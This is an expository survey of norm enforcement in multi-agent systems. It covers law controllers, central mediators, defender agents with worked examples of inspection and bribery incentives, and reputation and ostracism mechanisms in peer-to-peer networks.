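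Minsky and Ungureanu report detailed measurements of the controller itself. A ruling took about 3.5 milliseconds, and a controller serving between one and ten clients handled 290 to 390 events per second on a workstation of the time. They expected better software to cut the time for a ruling to 1 millisecond, so they used that value. Putting 3.5 milliseconds into the same formula raises the overhead of controllers on members' own machines to about 0.07 on a wide-area network and 1.4 on a local one. In 2014 Minsky put the overhead at 30 to 100 microseconds for the laws he used most. Rulings therefore take little time, and the remaining overhead comes from sending messages to a controller that the member can't tamper with.

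The advantage over a central coordinator grows with the size of the group. Minsky and Ungureanu estimate that a coordinator that needs 2 milliseconds per message becomes congested above 500 messages per second. If *n* members each have their own controller and traffic is evenly spread, the limit is 500*n* messages per second, or 50,000 for 100 members. A very active member slows its own controller and perhaps the agents it deals with, but not the whole group.

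### One mediator for the whole system

*Enhancing the Environment with a Law-Governed Service for Monitoring and Enforcing Behavior* (Paes, Carvalho and colleagues, 2007) instead describes M-Law, middleware that sends every message through a shared mediator, which holds the rules and the state of all conversations. The mediator checks each message against the rules, then either passes it on or blocks it and applies any consequences the law specifies.

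Designers write the rules in XMLaw, a language that has scenes and protocols like those of electronic institutions. It also has clocks that can switch norms on and off. In one example, from a trading competition where manufacturers buy components from suppliers, each manufacturer may send only a certain number of requests for quotation a day. A counter goes up with every request and returns to zero when a clock signals the next day. A law controller could enforce this norm just as well, because the counter tracks only one manufacturer's own messages.

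Paes and colleagues acknowledge that a central mediator may become a bottleneck in very large systems. But it makes rules about the whole system easy to write, because all the facts are in one place and one machine runs all the clocks. Law controllers each use their own clock, so a day may end at slightly different times on different controllers.

Paes and colleagues tried M-Law on a prototype of part of SELIC, the system in which Brazil's central bank registers and settles trades in government securities. The prototype had ten agents and one mediator, compared with 4,900 participants in the real system in December 2004. They found the rules easier to read and change than when they were mixed into the program's code, but they report no timings, so the experiment provides little evidence about the bottleneck. SELIC is also a favourable case, since the central bank already acts as an intermediary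 between the participants.

### Passing obligations between conversations

Some norms connect conversations that have different participants. *A Distributed Architecture for Norm Management in Multi-Agent Systems* (García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and Vasconcelos, 2007) describes an online marketplace where clients and suppliers negotiate in one scene, clients pay in a second, and the suppliers' workers do the job in a third. A client that accepts an offer must pay, and once it has paid, a worker must do the job, even though the worker took no part in the negotiation or the payment.

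The architecture adds agents called normative managers to AMELI, which hold the rules connecting scenes. When a client accepts an offer, the scene manager of the negotiation informs a normative manager. If a rule applies, the normative manager sends the new obligation to the scene manager of the payment scene, which passes it to the client's governor, and the governor tells the client. A normative manager receives updates only about the kinds of change its rules mention, and designers can divide the rules among several normative managers to spread the load.

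A new obligation can conflict with an existing norm, such as when a worker is obliged to paint while painting is prohibited. Checking in advance that no sequence of events could cause a conflict is computationally intractable, so the scene manager resolves conflicts as they arise, either by ignoring the new norm or by removing the old ones. García-Camino and colleagues give this job to scene managers because a governor has only its own member's record, but a ban on painting may apply to every painter in the scene, including those who join later.

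In law-governed interaction, one agent's message can create an obligation for another. In R2, the seller's acceptance creates an obligation for the buyer as soon as it arrives at the buyer's controller. García-Camino and colleagues object that this is impossible because a norm can only concern the actions of the controller's own member. Their objection is too strong, but it holds up better when the affected agent, like the painter, is not party to the exchange. A law could order the client's controller to notify the painter's controller of the payment, but the client's controller would first need a record of the painter's name. In their design, the scene manager has the list of painters.

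They describe the procedures in detail but do not report any speed tests. They leave norms that involve time for future work, so enforcing the payment deadline in norm (b) would require extending the method further.

### Norms about the whole group

"No seller may make more than ten sales a day" is a local norm. Each seller's controller counts the acceptances its member sends and blocks the eleventh. "The market may make at most ten sales a day" is a global norm. Suppose the market has made nine sales and two sellers accept offers at the same moment. Each controller records only its own member's sales, so both acceptances go through and the market makes eleven.

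One remedy is to send every acceptance through a single agent that keeps the count. Minsky and Ungureanu show that a law can always require this, and that law-governed interaction can therefore enforce any policy that a central coordinator can. But the counting agent is then a shared manager, and it becomes a bottleneck. The controllers still help a little, because they can limit how often each member messages the counting agent so that no one member swamps it.

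Another option is to keep several copies of the count and update them all after each sale. Paes and colleagues warn that the messages needed to keep the copies consistent may not scale. In *Distributed norm management for multi-agent systems* (2011), Vasconcelos, García-Camino and colleagues still argue for distributing norm management, because a central record creates a bottleneck and a single point of failure.

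Adapting the database law could reduce the messages needed to enforce this norm. Each morning, a regulator could issue ten sale permits and share them among the sellers. A seller's controller would use up one permit for each acceptance, and sellers could pass permits to one another. The market could never exceed ten sales, and no controller would need the total. However, the market might make only seven sales if a seller with no customers kept three permits. A rule returning unused permits to the regulator would help, but it would send more messages through the regulator.

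Permits work here because a designer can divide a limit of ten in advance. A designer cannot do this for a norm such as "no seller may sell while another seller offers the same good for less", because each controller would need the other sellers' current prices, which might have changed by the time they arrived.

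## Why would a defender agent do its duty?

A defender agent does its duty if it expects to be worse off for neglecting it. Guido Boella and Leendert van der Torre built a theory of enforcement on this idea in a series of papers from 2003 onwards. Governors and law controllers need no such incentive, because they are part of the infrastructure and are programmed to apply the rules. But they can check only the messages that pass through them. Finding out whether a parcel arrived, or whether two buyers have secretly agreed on a price, requires an agent that can decide what to investigate, and such an agent can also decide to do nothing.

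*Norm governed multiagent systems* (Boella and van der Torre, 2003) distributes the work of authority over three levels, whereas the usual picture has a single authority that imposes obligations on everyone. The ordinary members at the bottom are bound by the norms. Defender agents in the middle have a duty to monitor the members and sanction violations. A normative system at the top issues the norms and monitors the defenders. In the small market, the members are the buyers and sellers, a defender checks whether buyers have paid, and the market itself is the normative system.

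The defender's duty is therefore a norm too. Boella and van der Torre (2008) call it a procedural norm in *Substantive and procedural norms in normative multiagent systems*. Procedural norms motivate agents with a role in the normative system to recognise violations or apply sanctions. The idea comes from law, where procedural norms address legislators, lawyers and police officers. If the norm for buyers is to pay by the deadline, the defender's procedural norm is to check each sale and fine buyers who haven't paid.

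### An obligation as the goals of an authority

Boella and van der Torre, in *From the Theory of Mind to the Construction of Social Reality*, define an obligation by what an authority wants. Agent *a* has an obligation towards normative agent *b* to do *x* in context *c*, on pain of sanction *s*, exactly when three conditions hold:

1. If *b* believes that *c* holds, *b* wants *x* to hold too and wants *a* to decide to do *x*.
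2. If *b* believes that *c* holds and *x* does not, *b* has the goal of treating this as a violation and sanctioning *a* with *s*.
3. *a* desires not to be sanctioned.

They write this as O*ab*(*x*, *s* | *c*). The market's two norms fit the same pattern:

```
a = buyer,     b = market:  O( pay,            fine    | seller accepted )
a = defender,  b = market:  O( check and fine, penalty | deadline passed )
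```

A market can meet the definition without having a mind. Boella and van der Torre borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and goals because doing so predicts its behaviour, whether or not it has them. The system's goals come from its members. For example, people who want to avoid accidents pass that goal to the traffic system, and it becomes the content of an obligation.

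The definition covers only what the authority wants, so an obligation can exist without anyone enforcing it. The market may want to fine late buyers but overlook one, or decide that a fine isn't worth the effort. A buyer deciding what to do therefore has to predict what the market will actually do.

Because of the third condition, a buyer that doesn't mind the fine has no obligation to pay under this definition, though most people would say it still owes the money. This matters little for predicting behaviour, since the threat of a fine would not influence such a buyer anyway. But a seller trying to recover the price would need a different definition.

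*Modeling Control Mechanisms with Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2006) applied the approach to the Renewables Obligation, a United Kingdom scheme to encourage renewable energy production. The paper translated the scheme's norms into conditional beliefs and goals of the normative system, covering both detection and sanctions. The model could represent the evidence the scheme relied on as well as its rules. This suggests that the definition can describe real regulation, but it doesn't show whether the scheme's participants comply.

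### The chain of predictions

A normative system, in this theory, cannot act by itself. It acts only through members and representatives, so it has to get a defender to do the watching. The reasoning that makes this possible runs backwards from the last move to the first:

1. The market wants defenders to check sales. If it finds that a defender has not, it penalises the defender.
2. The defender predicts this. It dislikes the penalty more than the work, so it checks the sales and fines buyers who haven't paid.
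3. The buyer predicts what the defender will do. It dislikes the fine more than it likes keeping the money, so it pays.

Boella and van der Torre showed in 2003 that a normative system can delegate monitoring and sanctioning when members model the defenders and the defenders model the normative system. Their argument requires both conditions.

This way of predicting others is called recursive modelling. One agent's model of another can include the other's model of a third, and so on, although a real agent can manage only a finite number of layers. The buyer needs two layers, because its model of the defender has to include the defender's model of the market.

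The theory is qualitative, with no prices or probabilities. Rules determine an agent's beliefs, desires and goals, and agents differ in how they rank their motivations. A buyer that expects a fine for not paying will pay only if it ranks avoiding fines above keeping its money. The theory shows how this reasoning works, but a designer cannot use it to decide how large a penalty to set.

A local authority can take the defender's place in the chain. *Policy Management for Virtual Communities of Agents* (Boella and van der Torre, 2003) considers communities with both local and global authorities. A member models its local authority as an agent that is itself subject to norms and therefore models the global authority. Suppose the small market joins a federation of markets. Its operator might prefer to be lenient because buyers bring in fees. The federation can give the operator a reason to be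 strict by penalising markets that publish a payment norm but never enforce it.

### What it costs to keep a defender honest

The figures below are invented, and the reasoning differs from Boella and van der Torre's. The agents here multiply each gain or loss by its probability and choose the action that leaves them best off on average.

A buyer owes 10, so not paying saves it 10. The fine is 30, and a fined buyer keeps the 10 it saved. If *p* is the chance of a fine, the buyer pays when

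30 × *p* > 10, so *p* > 1/3.

Checking a sale costs the defender 2 in time and computation. The market inspects the defender's work on one sale in ten, chosen at random, and an inspection always reveals whether the defender checked. If the penalty for idleness is *F*, the defender works when

*F* × 1/10 > 2, so *F* > 20.

A flat wage would not change this figure, because an idle defender would collect the wage too.

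Bribery is much harder to deter. Once the defender has caught a buyer, that buyer would pay up to 30 to escape the fine. If an inspection always reveals a bribe and the penalty for taking one is *B*, the defender refuses even the largest bribe when

*B* × 1/10 > 30, so *B* > 300.

| Temptation | Most it is worth | Chance of discovery | What deters it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer does not pay | 10 | *p* | A fine of 30, if *p* is above 1/3 |
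| Defender does not check | 2 | 1/10 | A penalty above 20 |
| Defender takes a bribe | 30 | 1/10 | A penalty above 300 |

If the penalty for bribery were only 200, it would cost the defender 20 on average, and any bribe between 20 and 30 would leave both sides better off. The defender would check every sale and appear to find nothing wrong, except when an inspection caught it.

Ruling out bribes altogether takes a penalty of 300, but a lower one can still deter buyers from cheating. With a penalty of 120, the defender accepts no bribe below 12. A buyer that is certain to be caught would save 10 by not paying the seller but spend at least 12 on the bribe, so it does better to pay. Bribes would still occur when a buyer missed the deadline by mistake, and the market would not learn of most of these violations.

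Raising the fine deters buyers but also increases the bribe they would offer a defender. A fine of 60 would deter buyers at a one-in-six chance of being caught, but a buyer who was caught would pay up to 60 to escape it, so the penalty for bribery would have to exceed 600. Fining the buyer as well when an inspection exposes a bribe helps a little. With the original fine of 30, the buyer would then have a one-in-ten chance of paying both the bribe and the fine, so it would offer at most 27, and the penalty for bribery would have to exceed 270 instead of 300.

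The market also has to be able to collect the penalty. If the defender has deposited only 50 and has nothing else to lose, a penalty of 300 deters it no more than a penalty of 50. To rule out bribes, the market would then have to inspect more than 60% of sales, which means doing most of the defender's job itself. Inspecting just over 4% of sales would still be enough to deter idleness.

### Choosing a law and choosing how to enforce it

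The fine, the inspection rate and the two penalties form a control system, and the market could change all of them without changing the payment norm. *Enforceable Social Laws* (Boella and van der Torre, 2005) treats choosing a control system as a separate problem from choosing a law, with computational difficulties that choosing a law does not have. It also studies the properties of sanction-based control systems, and monitoring when the system cannot observe everything.

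They start from the stable social law, which Tennenholtz (1998) defines in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*. A social law is a restriction on the strategies that agents may use. Boella and van der Torre, in *Norm Negotiation in Multiagent Systems*, restate the definitions for two agents. Each agent judges a strategy by the worst result it could lead to, given what the other agent might do. A law is useful, relative to a target level *e*, if it leaves each agent a strategy that guarantees at least *e*. A useful law is quasi-stable if neither agent can guarantee itself more by breaking it while the other obeys.

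In symbols, let *S* and *T* be the two agents' sets of strategies, and let the law restrict them to *S′* and *T′*. The first agent has no reason to break the law when no strategy *s* outside *S′* satisfies

min over *t* in *T′* of *U*₁(*s*, *t*) > max over *s′* in *S′* of min over *t* in *T′* of *U*₁(*s′*, *t*)

where *U*₁ is the first agent's payoff. The condition for the second agent is the same with the roles exchanged.

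A sale in the small market shows why a useful law may still need enforcement. In another constructed example, the goods are worth 16 to the buyer, cost the seller 4 to supply and sell for 10. Each cell gives the buyer's payoff and then the seller's:

| | Seller delivers | Seller keeps the goods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer pays | 6, 6 | −10, 10 |
| Buyer does not pay | 16, −4 | 0, 0 |

Without a law, the buyer and seller can each guarantee themselves at most 0, by not paying or not delivering. The law "buyers pay and sellers deliver" guarantees each of them 6, so it is useful for any target up to 6. But it is not quasi-stable, because when the other party obeys the law, a buyer that doesn't pay gets 16 instead of 6, and a seller that keeps the goods gets 10.

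This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Boella and van der Torre note that agents reach the good outcome in such games only with sanctions. They contrast it with a law about which side of the road to drive on, which needs no sanctions because nobody gains by driving on the left when everyone else drives on the right.

With a fine of 30, the law is stable for agents that go by average payoffs if the chance of a fine exceeds 1/3 for buyers, as before, and 2/15 for sellers, who gain only 4 by cheating. A defender that checks two sales in five at random is therefore enough for both, provided that nobody can predict which sales it will check. A fine of 100 would reduce the defender's work to checking little more than one sale in ten, but a caught buyer would then pay a bribe of up to 100, and the penalty for bribery would have to rise above 1,000. The law is the same in both cases, and which control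 system is cheaper depends on whether checking sales or collecting large penalties from defenders costs the market more.

Some useful laws have no workable control system. A ban on secret price agreements might benefit most of the market, but if no defender can observe the agreements, no fine will make the ban stable. A designer could then consider regimentation, which changes what agents are able to do. *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, uses a formal game to compare regimentation with other ways of securing compliance.

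Whether members should want the law also depends on how much control costs. In *Norm Negotiation*, agents bargain over the obligations and the sanctions or rewards together, and accept a norm only if agents will follow it and following it fulfils the desires that led them to negotiate. In the example, the law is worth 12 per sale to the buyer and seller together. If a defender checks every sale at a cost of 2, they are still 10 better off. If checking cost 13, they would do better to trade only with partners they already trusted.

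Boella and van der Torre criticise this game-theoretic approach themselves. It describes all agents in the same way, which makes it hard to distinguish kinds of agent, and it does not explain how the agents arrive at the target level or the law. They say that these drawbacks seem to remain even with a normative system that enforces the law. The uniform description is a problem for a theory of defenders because a table of payoffs lists a defender as just another player, without showing that it may fine a buyer but not the reverse.

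### The power to decide what counts as a violation

In the example so far, anyone who looks can see whether a buyer has broken the norm. Often, though, someone has to decide whether the buyer has broken it, for instance when the buyer may have paid by bank transfer.

Boella and van der Torre treat violations the way the philosopher John Searle treats money. A piece of paper counts as a five-euro note only because a community accepts a rule that it does. Similarly, a missing payment is a plain fact that becomes a violation when the normative system treats it as one. The system acts only through its representatives, so some agent has to make that finding on its behalf. Authorising an agent to do so is delegation of power, which is more than delegating a task. A defender with only a task can report that it found no payment, whereas one with the power changes the buyer's standing by its decision,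 even a mistaken one.

Boella (2004), in *Game specification in normative multiagent system*, separates powers as a state does. Legislators create and revise obligations, judges have the power to count behaviour as a violation, policemen can apply sanctions, and all other agents are citizens.

Dividing the work between a judge and a policeman that may act only on the judge's decision makes it harder to fine an innocent buyer, but doesn't help a seller that hasn't been paid. To have an innocent buyer fined, a corrupt seller would need to win over both agents or deceive the judge. A guilty buyer needs to bribe only one of them, since a fine requires both to act. Each agent would need to face the penalty of more than 300 from the example.

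The power to judge also makes corruption harder to prove. An inspector can check fairly easily whether the defender looked up a payment. But if a judge has accepted a buyer's excuse, the inspector has to decide whether the excuse was good, and an honest mistake may look the same as a bribed decision. If inspections exposed only half of the bribes behind such decisions, the penalty would have to double to 600.

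### When a member misjudges the defender

A buyer responds to what it expects the defender to do, so a diligent defender does not deter a buyer that thinks it is lazy. Suppose the defender checks every sale, but the buyer thinks the chance of a check is only one in four. The buyer expects to save 10 by not paying and to lose 7.5 in fines, so it keeps the money and is then fined 30. The seller is left unpaid even though every agent above the buyer did its job. The opposite mistake does the market little harm, because a buyer that wrongly believes the defender is diligent pays on time, and the norm holds for as long as the belief lasts.

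Recursive modelling makes an agent likely to assume wrongly that others decide as it does. Boella and van der Torre observe that predicting another agent takes the least effort when one uses one's own way of making decisions. A buyer that cares little about penalties may therefore assume that defenders care little about them too. In an open system, where different firms wrote the buyer and the defender, there is little reason to expect them to be alike.

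A buyer could instead skip the modelling and go by the defender's record. If the market published how many late buyers the defender had fined last month, a simple program could estimate its chances of being fined without knowing why the defender acts as it does. This works well while conditions stay the same. If the market quietly stopped inspecting its defenders, a buyer that modelled the whole chain would stop paying as soon as it found out, while a buyer that went by the record would keep paying until fines became rare. The simpler buyer is better for the market in this case, but it would be slower to improve after a crackdown on lazy defenders.

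Buyers may also respond to risk differently than the designer assumed. Tennenholtz's agents consider only the worst case, so a buyer of this kind treats any possible fine as certain. It would pay even if the defender checked only one sale in a hundred, whereas a buyer that goes by the average outcome would not. The designer of an open market does not know which kind will join. Controls set for buyers that go by averages cover both kinds, though they require more checking than cautious buyers need. They do not cover a buyer that enjoys the gamble or has no money to pay the fine.

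### When the authority has no reason to inspect

In the theory, a defender does its duty because the authority above it aims to sanction idle defenders. Nothing above the authority gives it a reason to inspect them. It has the goal of sanctioning them because the definition of an obligation includes that goal, and the members are supposed to have handed the goal over to it. This is reasonable for describing how people think about a legal system. But when a company runs a market and inspections cost money, the theory assumes the company's willingness to inspect, which is what most needs explaining.

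A last invented example is what game theorists call an inspection game. Suppose an inspection costs the market 5, the penalty for idleness is 25, and the market keeps the penalty. If the defender always checks, inspections never catch it idle, so a market run only for profit stops inspecting. A defender that realises this stops checking. Inspections then become profitable again, and the market resumes them.

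Neither side can gain by changing its behaviour when the defender skips one sale in five and the market inspects 8% of sales. An inspection then brings in 25 × 1/5 = 5 on average, which equals its cost, and skipping a check costs the defender 25 × 8% = 2 on average, the same as doing it. A buyer that doesn't pay faces an 80% chance of a fine, far above the 1/3 needed to deter it. Enforcement can therefore work even if the defender sometimes skips checks and the market acts only for profit. But the lower rate of inspection raises the penalty needed to rule out bribes from 300 to 375. The result also depends on the market keeping the penalties it collects from the defender, because it would have no financial reason to inspect if they went to charity.

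The market could instead commit in advance by having a program choose one sale in ten at random for inspection and publish the results. The program saves no money by skipping inspections and can't be bribed, but members would still have to trust whoever can switch it off. If the market switched it off, sellers might leave, but only once they noticed, and the operator would save the cost of inspections until then.

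Adding an inspector agent above the defenders moves the problem up one level, since the inspector can also be idle or corrupt. An agent can model only finitely many levels, so at some level something other than fear of the level above has to ensure that agents do their duty. This could be a program that everyone can examine, an operator with a reputation to lose, members who punish one another for failing to punish, or a defender that does its duty because its developer built it to put obligations first. A defender of that last kind would check every sale even without inspections, but the market would have to trust the developer's claim that it was built that way.

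## How does a controller agent punish without the power to fine?

A controller agent punishes a violator by having other controllers lower the violator's reputation, so that the members they serve may refuse to deal with it. The fines discussed so far deter an agent only if someone can make it pay. Grizard, Vercouter and colleagues (2007) argue in *A Peer-to-Peer Normative System to Achieve Social Order* that this is unrealistic when agents are autonomous and run on different platforms, so they designed controller agents that work without fines. An agent's reputation consists of values that other agents keep, so they can lower it without the agent's cooperation.

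The setting is a peer-to-peer network, in which each member exchanges messages directly with a few neighbours, without a central server. File-sharing networks are the best-known example. Peer-to-peer networks work only if members pass on one another's requests, but this takes computing time and benefits someone else, so a selfish member would rather not do it. The norm that members must pass requests on is an obligation, so a filter cannot enforce it by blocking messages.

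### A second network on top of the first

Every member has its own controller agent, which has a copy of the rules and reads every message the member sends or receives. A law controller is also attached to one member, but it can stop messages, while a controller agent only reads them. Two controllers are neighbours exactly when their members are. Grizard and colleagues call the controllers' network an overlay.

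A controller keeps a reputation value between 0 and 1 for each neighbour of its member. It keeps none for the member itself, so it needs the other controllers to apply a sanction. Suppose member B sends member A a request that A has to pass on:

1. A drops the request. A's controller has seen it arrive and nothing go out, so it records a violation.
2. A's controller asks B's controller to lower A's reputation.
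3. B's controller lowers the value.
4. If B asks, its controller reports A's new reputation, and B may decide to stop dealing with A.

Members can ask their controllers about the rules as well as other agents' reputations, but they don't have to ask about either. Controllers don't share a single reputation score for each agent, so one neighbour's controller may rate agent A at 0.6 while another's rates it at 0.75, depending on what each has heard.

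In step 2, a controller reports the member it is attached to. Grizard and colleagues assume that it will, because a trusted third party deploys the controllers. They suggest that internet providers could host the controllers.

### Rules and conventions

Grizard and colleagues distinguish two kinds of norm, following the philosopher Raimo Tuomela. A rule comes from an authority, applies to the whole system and has a fixed sanction. A convention is what a particular group expects of its members, and nobody can know the sanction in advance. They write the two like this:

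```
rule(C, T, S+, S−)        in context C, an agent ought to do T;
                          S+ is the reward, S− the penalty
convention(C, T)          in context C, an agent ought to do T

sanction(Applier, Sanctioned, Weight)
```

The last line gives the form of S+ and S−, which specifies who applies the sanction, who receives it and how far the reputation moves. The small market's payment norm could be written as a rule in this way. The context would be that a seller has accepted an offer and the deadline has arrived, the task would be to have paid, and the penalty would be a fixed drop in the buyer's reputation. The drop would be the same for a debt of 10 as for a debt of 5,000, unless the designer wrote separate rules for large and small debts.

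Grizard and colleagues give the example of a convention about how far a file request should travel. Members looking for rare files want their requests to go a long way, while members looking for common ones prefer a less crowded network. Each member tells its controller which conventions it holds, and the controller informs the neighbouring controllers. When a neighbour breaks a convention, the controller tells its own member, which decides how to respond. They suggest that the member keep a separate reputation value for conventions and replace neighbours that score badly, so that members with similar habits gradually become neighbours.

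Conventions, unlike rules, let the offended agent decide that a particular breach doesn't matter. The experiment covers only rules because the software for conventions was unfinished.

### Fifty agents sharing files

Grizard and colleagues simulated a network of 50 agents. Each had two to five neighbours and owned 5 to 10 files from a common set of 100. In each of 15 cycles, every agent sent its neighbours three to five queries for files. Recipients answered if they had the file, and all of them were supposed to pass the query on. Each query carried a counter, known as its time to live, which started at 2 and fell by one at each step, so the query could reach only the sender's neighbours and their neighbours.

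In simplified form, the rule was:

```
C:   r receives a query from its neighbour s,
     the counter is above 1, and r has reason to trust s
T:   r passes the query to its own neighbours,
     with the counter reduced by 1
S+:  s's controller raises r's reputation by 0.01
S−:  s's controller lowers r's reputation by 0.02
```

Without the condition about trust, a member that shunned a violator would itself break the rule, and its controller would report it.

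All agents started with a reputation of 0.8 and obeyed the rule for five cycles. One agent then began to drop half of its neighbours' queries. Neighbours removed it once its reputation with them fell below 0.5, then ignored its queries and sent it none. The network passed on fewer of the agent's queries from about cycle 9 and none by cycle 12. The share of files the agent obtained also began to fall at cycle 9 and reached zero at cycle 11. The agent therefore lost the files it had joined the network to get, without anyone having to collect a fine.

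### How much cheating the numbers allow

Grizard and colleagues don't analyse their choice of +0.01 and −0.02, but it determines which violators get caught. If an agent drops a share *v* of the queries it should pass on, its reputation changes on average by

0.01 × (1 − *v*) − 0.02 × *v* = 0.01 − 0.03*v*

per query. This is zero when *v* is one third.

| Share of queries dropped | Average change per query | Queries needed to fall from 0.8 to 0.5 |
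| --- | --- | --- |
| One quarter | +0.0025 | Does not fall on average |
| One third | 0 | Does not fall on average |
| One half | −0.005 | 60 |
| All | −0.02 | 15 |

An agent that drops every fourth query gains 0.03 in reputation and loses 0.02 over four queries, so its reputation rises. The simulated violator was caught because it cheated more than it needed to. The same figures would work badly in the small market, where a buyer in the earlier example gained 6 if it paid and 16 if it didn't. A buyer that skipped every fourth payment would gain an average of 8.5 per purchase, and its reputation would still rise.

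The break-even share is the reward divided by the sum of the reward and the penalty, so a designer can lower it by raising the penalty. A penalty of 0.09 would lower it to 10%, but four dropped queries would then exclude a new agent, even if a network fault had caused them. A designer could also remove the reward, so that every violation counted permanently, but an agent that accidentally dropped one query in a hundred would then be excluded after about 1,600 queries.

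The reported timing doesn't fit the stated figures. A neighbour sends about four queries of its own per cycle. Only these put the violator under an obligation, because queries that the neighbour passes on arrive with their counter at 1. At that rate, 60 queries take 15 cycles, so the violator should have reached 0.5 at about cycle 20, after the simulation had ended. But the exclusions came four to seven cycles after the violator's first violation.

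One possible explanation is that the violator's controller reported each query to all the neighbouring controllers instead of only the sender's. The printed rule mentions only the sender's controller, but Grizard and colleagues write elsewhere that a controller alerts the neighbours "that are concerned by the violation", which could mean more than one. With three neighbours, the 60 queries would take five cycles. But all the controllers would then hold the same value, so the neighbours would remove the violator at the same time. The reported removals were spread over about three cycles.

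Another possibility is that the simulation never applied the rewards. The violator would then fall to 0.5 after fifteen dropped queries, which would take seven or eight cycles. That roughly matches the last removal but not the first. If the rewards did apply from the start, the timing is even harder to explain. Passing on about 20 queries in the first five cycles would have raised the violator's reputation to 1, and it would have taken 100 dropped queries to bring it down to 0.5. The experiment is still good evidence that the mechanism can exclude a persistent violator, but it isn't a reliable guide to how quickly.

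The test was also small, with one violator surrounded by agents that always obeyed the rule. Grizard and colleagues conclude that agents with good reputations end up at the centre of communities of similar agents, but they present results only for the violator. They leave the effect of agents joining or leaving to future work.

Exclusion was also permanent, because a removed agent receives no more queries and so cannot earn back its reputation by passing them on. An agent that dropped queries because of a fault would stay excluded even after its owner repaired it. Grizard and colleagues note that they could have allowed forgiveness by letting removed agents continue to earn rewards.

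### Exclusion by ordinary members

Members can also exclude violators without controllers, if they remember who cheated them and warn others. In *Friends No More*, Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer propose ostracism as a way to sanction an agent that refuses to pay, the same problem Grizard and colleagues start from. Ostracism requires members to refuse to deal with a violator and to keep it from dealing with anyone else.

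Controller agents can punish without fining because, in this design, a member needs other agents' cooperation to find a partner. It asks its neighbours for their neighbours, then asks those agents for theirs, and so on, and every agent along the path has to cooperate. In simulations with 100 agents, violations became rarer as more of the law-abiding members took part in enforcement. When nearly all of them did, violators mostly cheated other violators.

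A larger study by the same researchers, *A multiagent network for peer norm enforcement* (2009), divides enforcement into four behaviours. An avoiding member refuses to deal with a known violator. A blocking member also refuses to give the violator the names of its own neighbours. A protecting member leaves the violator out when it gives names to others. An informing member that has been cheated tells the agents along the path what happened.

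These behaviours limit how much damage a violator can do. Suppose ten of a network's 100 members are violators, and each member has ten neighbours. If every member avoids known violators, each violator can cheat each of the other 99 members only once, for at most 990 violations in total. If every member practises all four behaviours, each violator can cheat only once through each of its neighbours, and the limit falls to 100. The proof assumes that every member takes part, including the violators, and that no new information arrives while a member is looking for a partner.

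Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues ran 552,960 simulations without either assumption. Enforcers made up between 10% and 50% of members. All enforcers avoided known violators, while the other behaviours were on in some simulations and off in others. The researchers measured the violation rate, the share of a violator's potential interactions that ended in a violation.

| Change | Average fall in the violation rate, in percentage points |
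| --- | --- |
| Enforcers rise from 10% to 50% of members | 17.79 |
| Enforcers protect | 7.37 |
| Enforcers block | 3.05 |
| Enforcers inform | 0.26 |

The weak effect of informing surprised the researchers. It lowered the violation rate by 1.15 points in short runs, when few members had met a violator yet, but raised it by 0.40 points in runs with more rounds than agents. The warnings went to every agent along the path, including some violators, which learned who the enforcers were and looked for victims elsewhere.

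*Friends No More* found that ostracism works best in a tree, a network that branches like a family tree, because enforcers at the branching points hear about many violations. But in the larger study trees were the worst shape, with a violation rate 13.37 points above that of random networks. Violators could now use what they heard to avoid enforcers, and those at branching points heard as much as enforcers there did.

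Controller agents are less exposed to this problem. A controller reads the violator's own messages, so the violator can't avoid being reported by choosing a victim that nobody protects. But members have to accept a third party that reads everything. Ostracism needs no such party, but it depends on members being honest about who cheated them. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues deal with false accusations by sending each interaction in encrypted form through the agents on the path. If a member later reveals the content, those agents can encrypt it again and compare it with the message they carried. Ye and Steinhardt tested a mechanism with no such check, in which a report alone was enough to remove an agent.

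Either form of exclusion can also hurt bystanders. If a member is the only link between two parts of a network, cutting it off separates them. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues warn that a violator in that position could threaten to split the network to escape enforcement. New links would remove the threat, but a violator could use those links too.

Researchers have since built similar mechanisms for agents that run on language models. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) describes one called RepuNet, in which agents update one another's scores based on encounters and gossip, and use the scores to decide which connections to keep. RepuNet relies on some altruistic agents being placed in the population at the start. The paper's own method, ALIGN, is meant for entirely self-interested agents and replaces scores with free-form messages. These can include context that a score leaves out, for example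 that a buyer paid late because its bank was closed. *Gossip Agents* (2026) studies learning agents whose connections change, and notes that earlier work on gossip usually assumes a fixed network.

### A public scoreboard

Under both designs, an agent's standing depends on who is asked. Hübner, Vercouter and Boissier (2009), in *Instrumenting Multi-agent Organisations with Artifacts to Support Reputation Processes*, propose a scoreboard that every agent in an organisation can read. The scoreboard is a passive tool, one of the organisational artifacts in Boissier and Hübner's framework, and it calculates scores from the organisation's records instead of collecting ratings. Agents then use the scores to form reputations, which can differ from the scores themselves. In an organisation where everyone breaks the norms, they might think quite well of a frequent violator.

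The score combines three measures, each between 0 and 1:

- Obedience, *o*, is the share of an agent's obligatory goals that it has achieved.
- Pro-activeness, *p*, is the number of goals it achieved without having to, divided by the number of goals in all the organisation's joint tasks.
- Results, *r*, is the share of the joint tasks it took part in that succeeded.

The overall score is a weighted mean,

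*e* = (γ*o* + δ*p* + ε*r*) / (γ + δ + ε)

where the organisation chooses the weights γ, δ and ε. Take an agent with an obedience of 0.8, a pro-activeness of 0.1 and results of 0.6. With weights of 2, 1 and 1, its score is

(2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.6) / 4 = 2.3 / 4 = 0.575.

If it had met all its obligations, it would have scored 0.675, so neglecting one obligation in five cost it 0.1.

Hübner and colleagues illustrate the formula with three agents that write papers together. Bob edits all three papers, Alice works on the first and third, and Marc on the second and third. The second paper fails even though Bob and Marc do everything required of them. On the third, Marc fails to compile the references and Alice does it for him. Hübner and colleagues use the weights 1, 5 and 2, and the last column below applies the weights 2, 1 and 1 to the same history.

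| Agent | Obedience | Pro-activeness | Results | Score, weights 1, 5, 2 | Score, weights 2, 1, 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | 3/3 | 1/18 | 2/2 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Bob | 12/12 | 0/18 | 2/3 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Marc | 3/4 | 0/18 | 1/2 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

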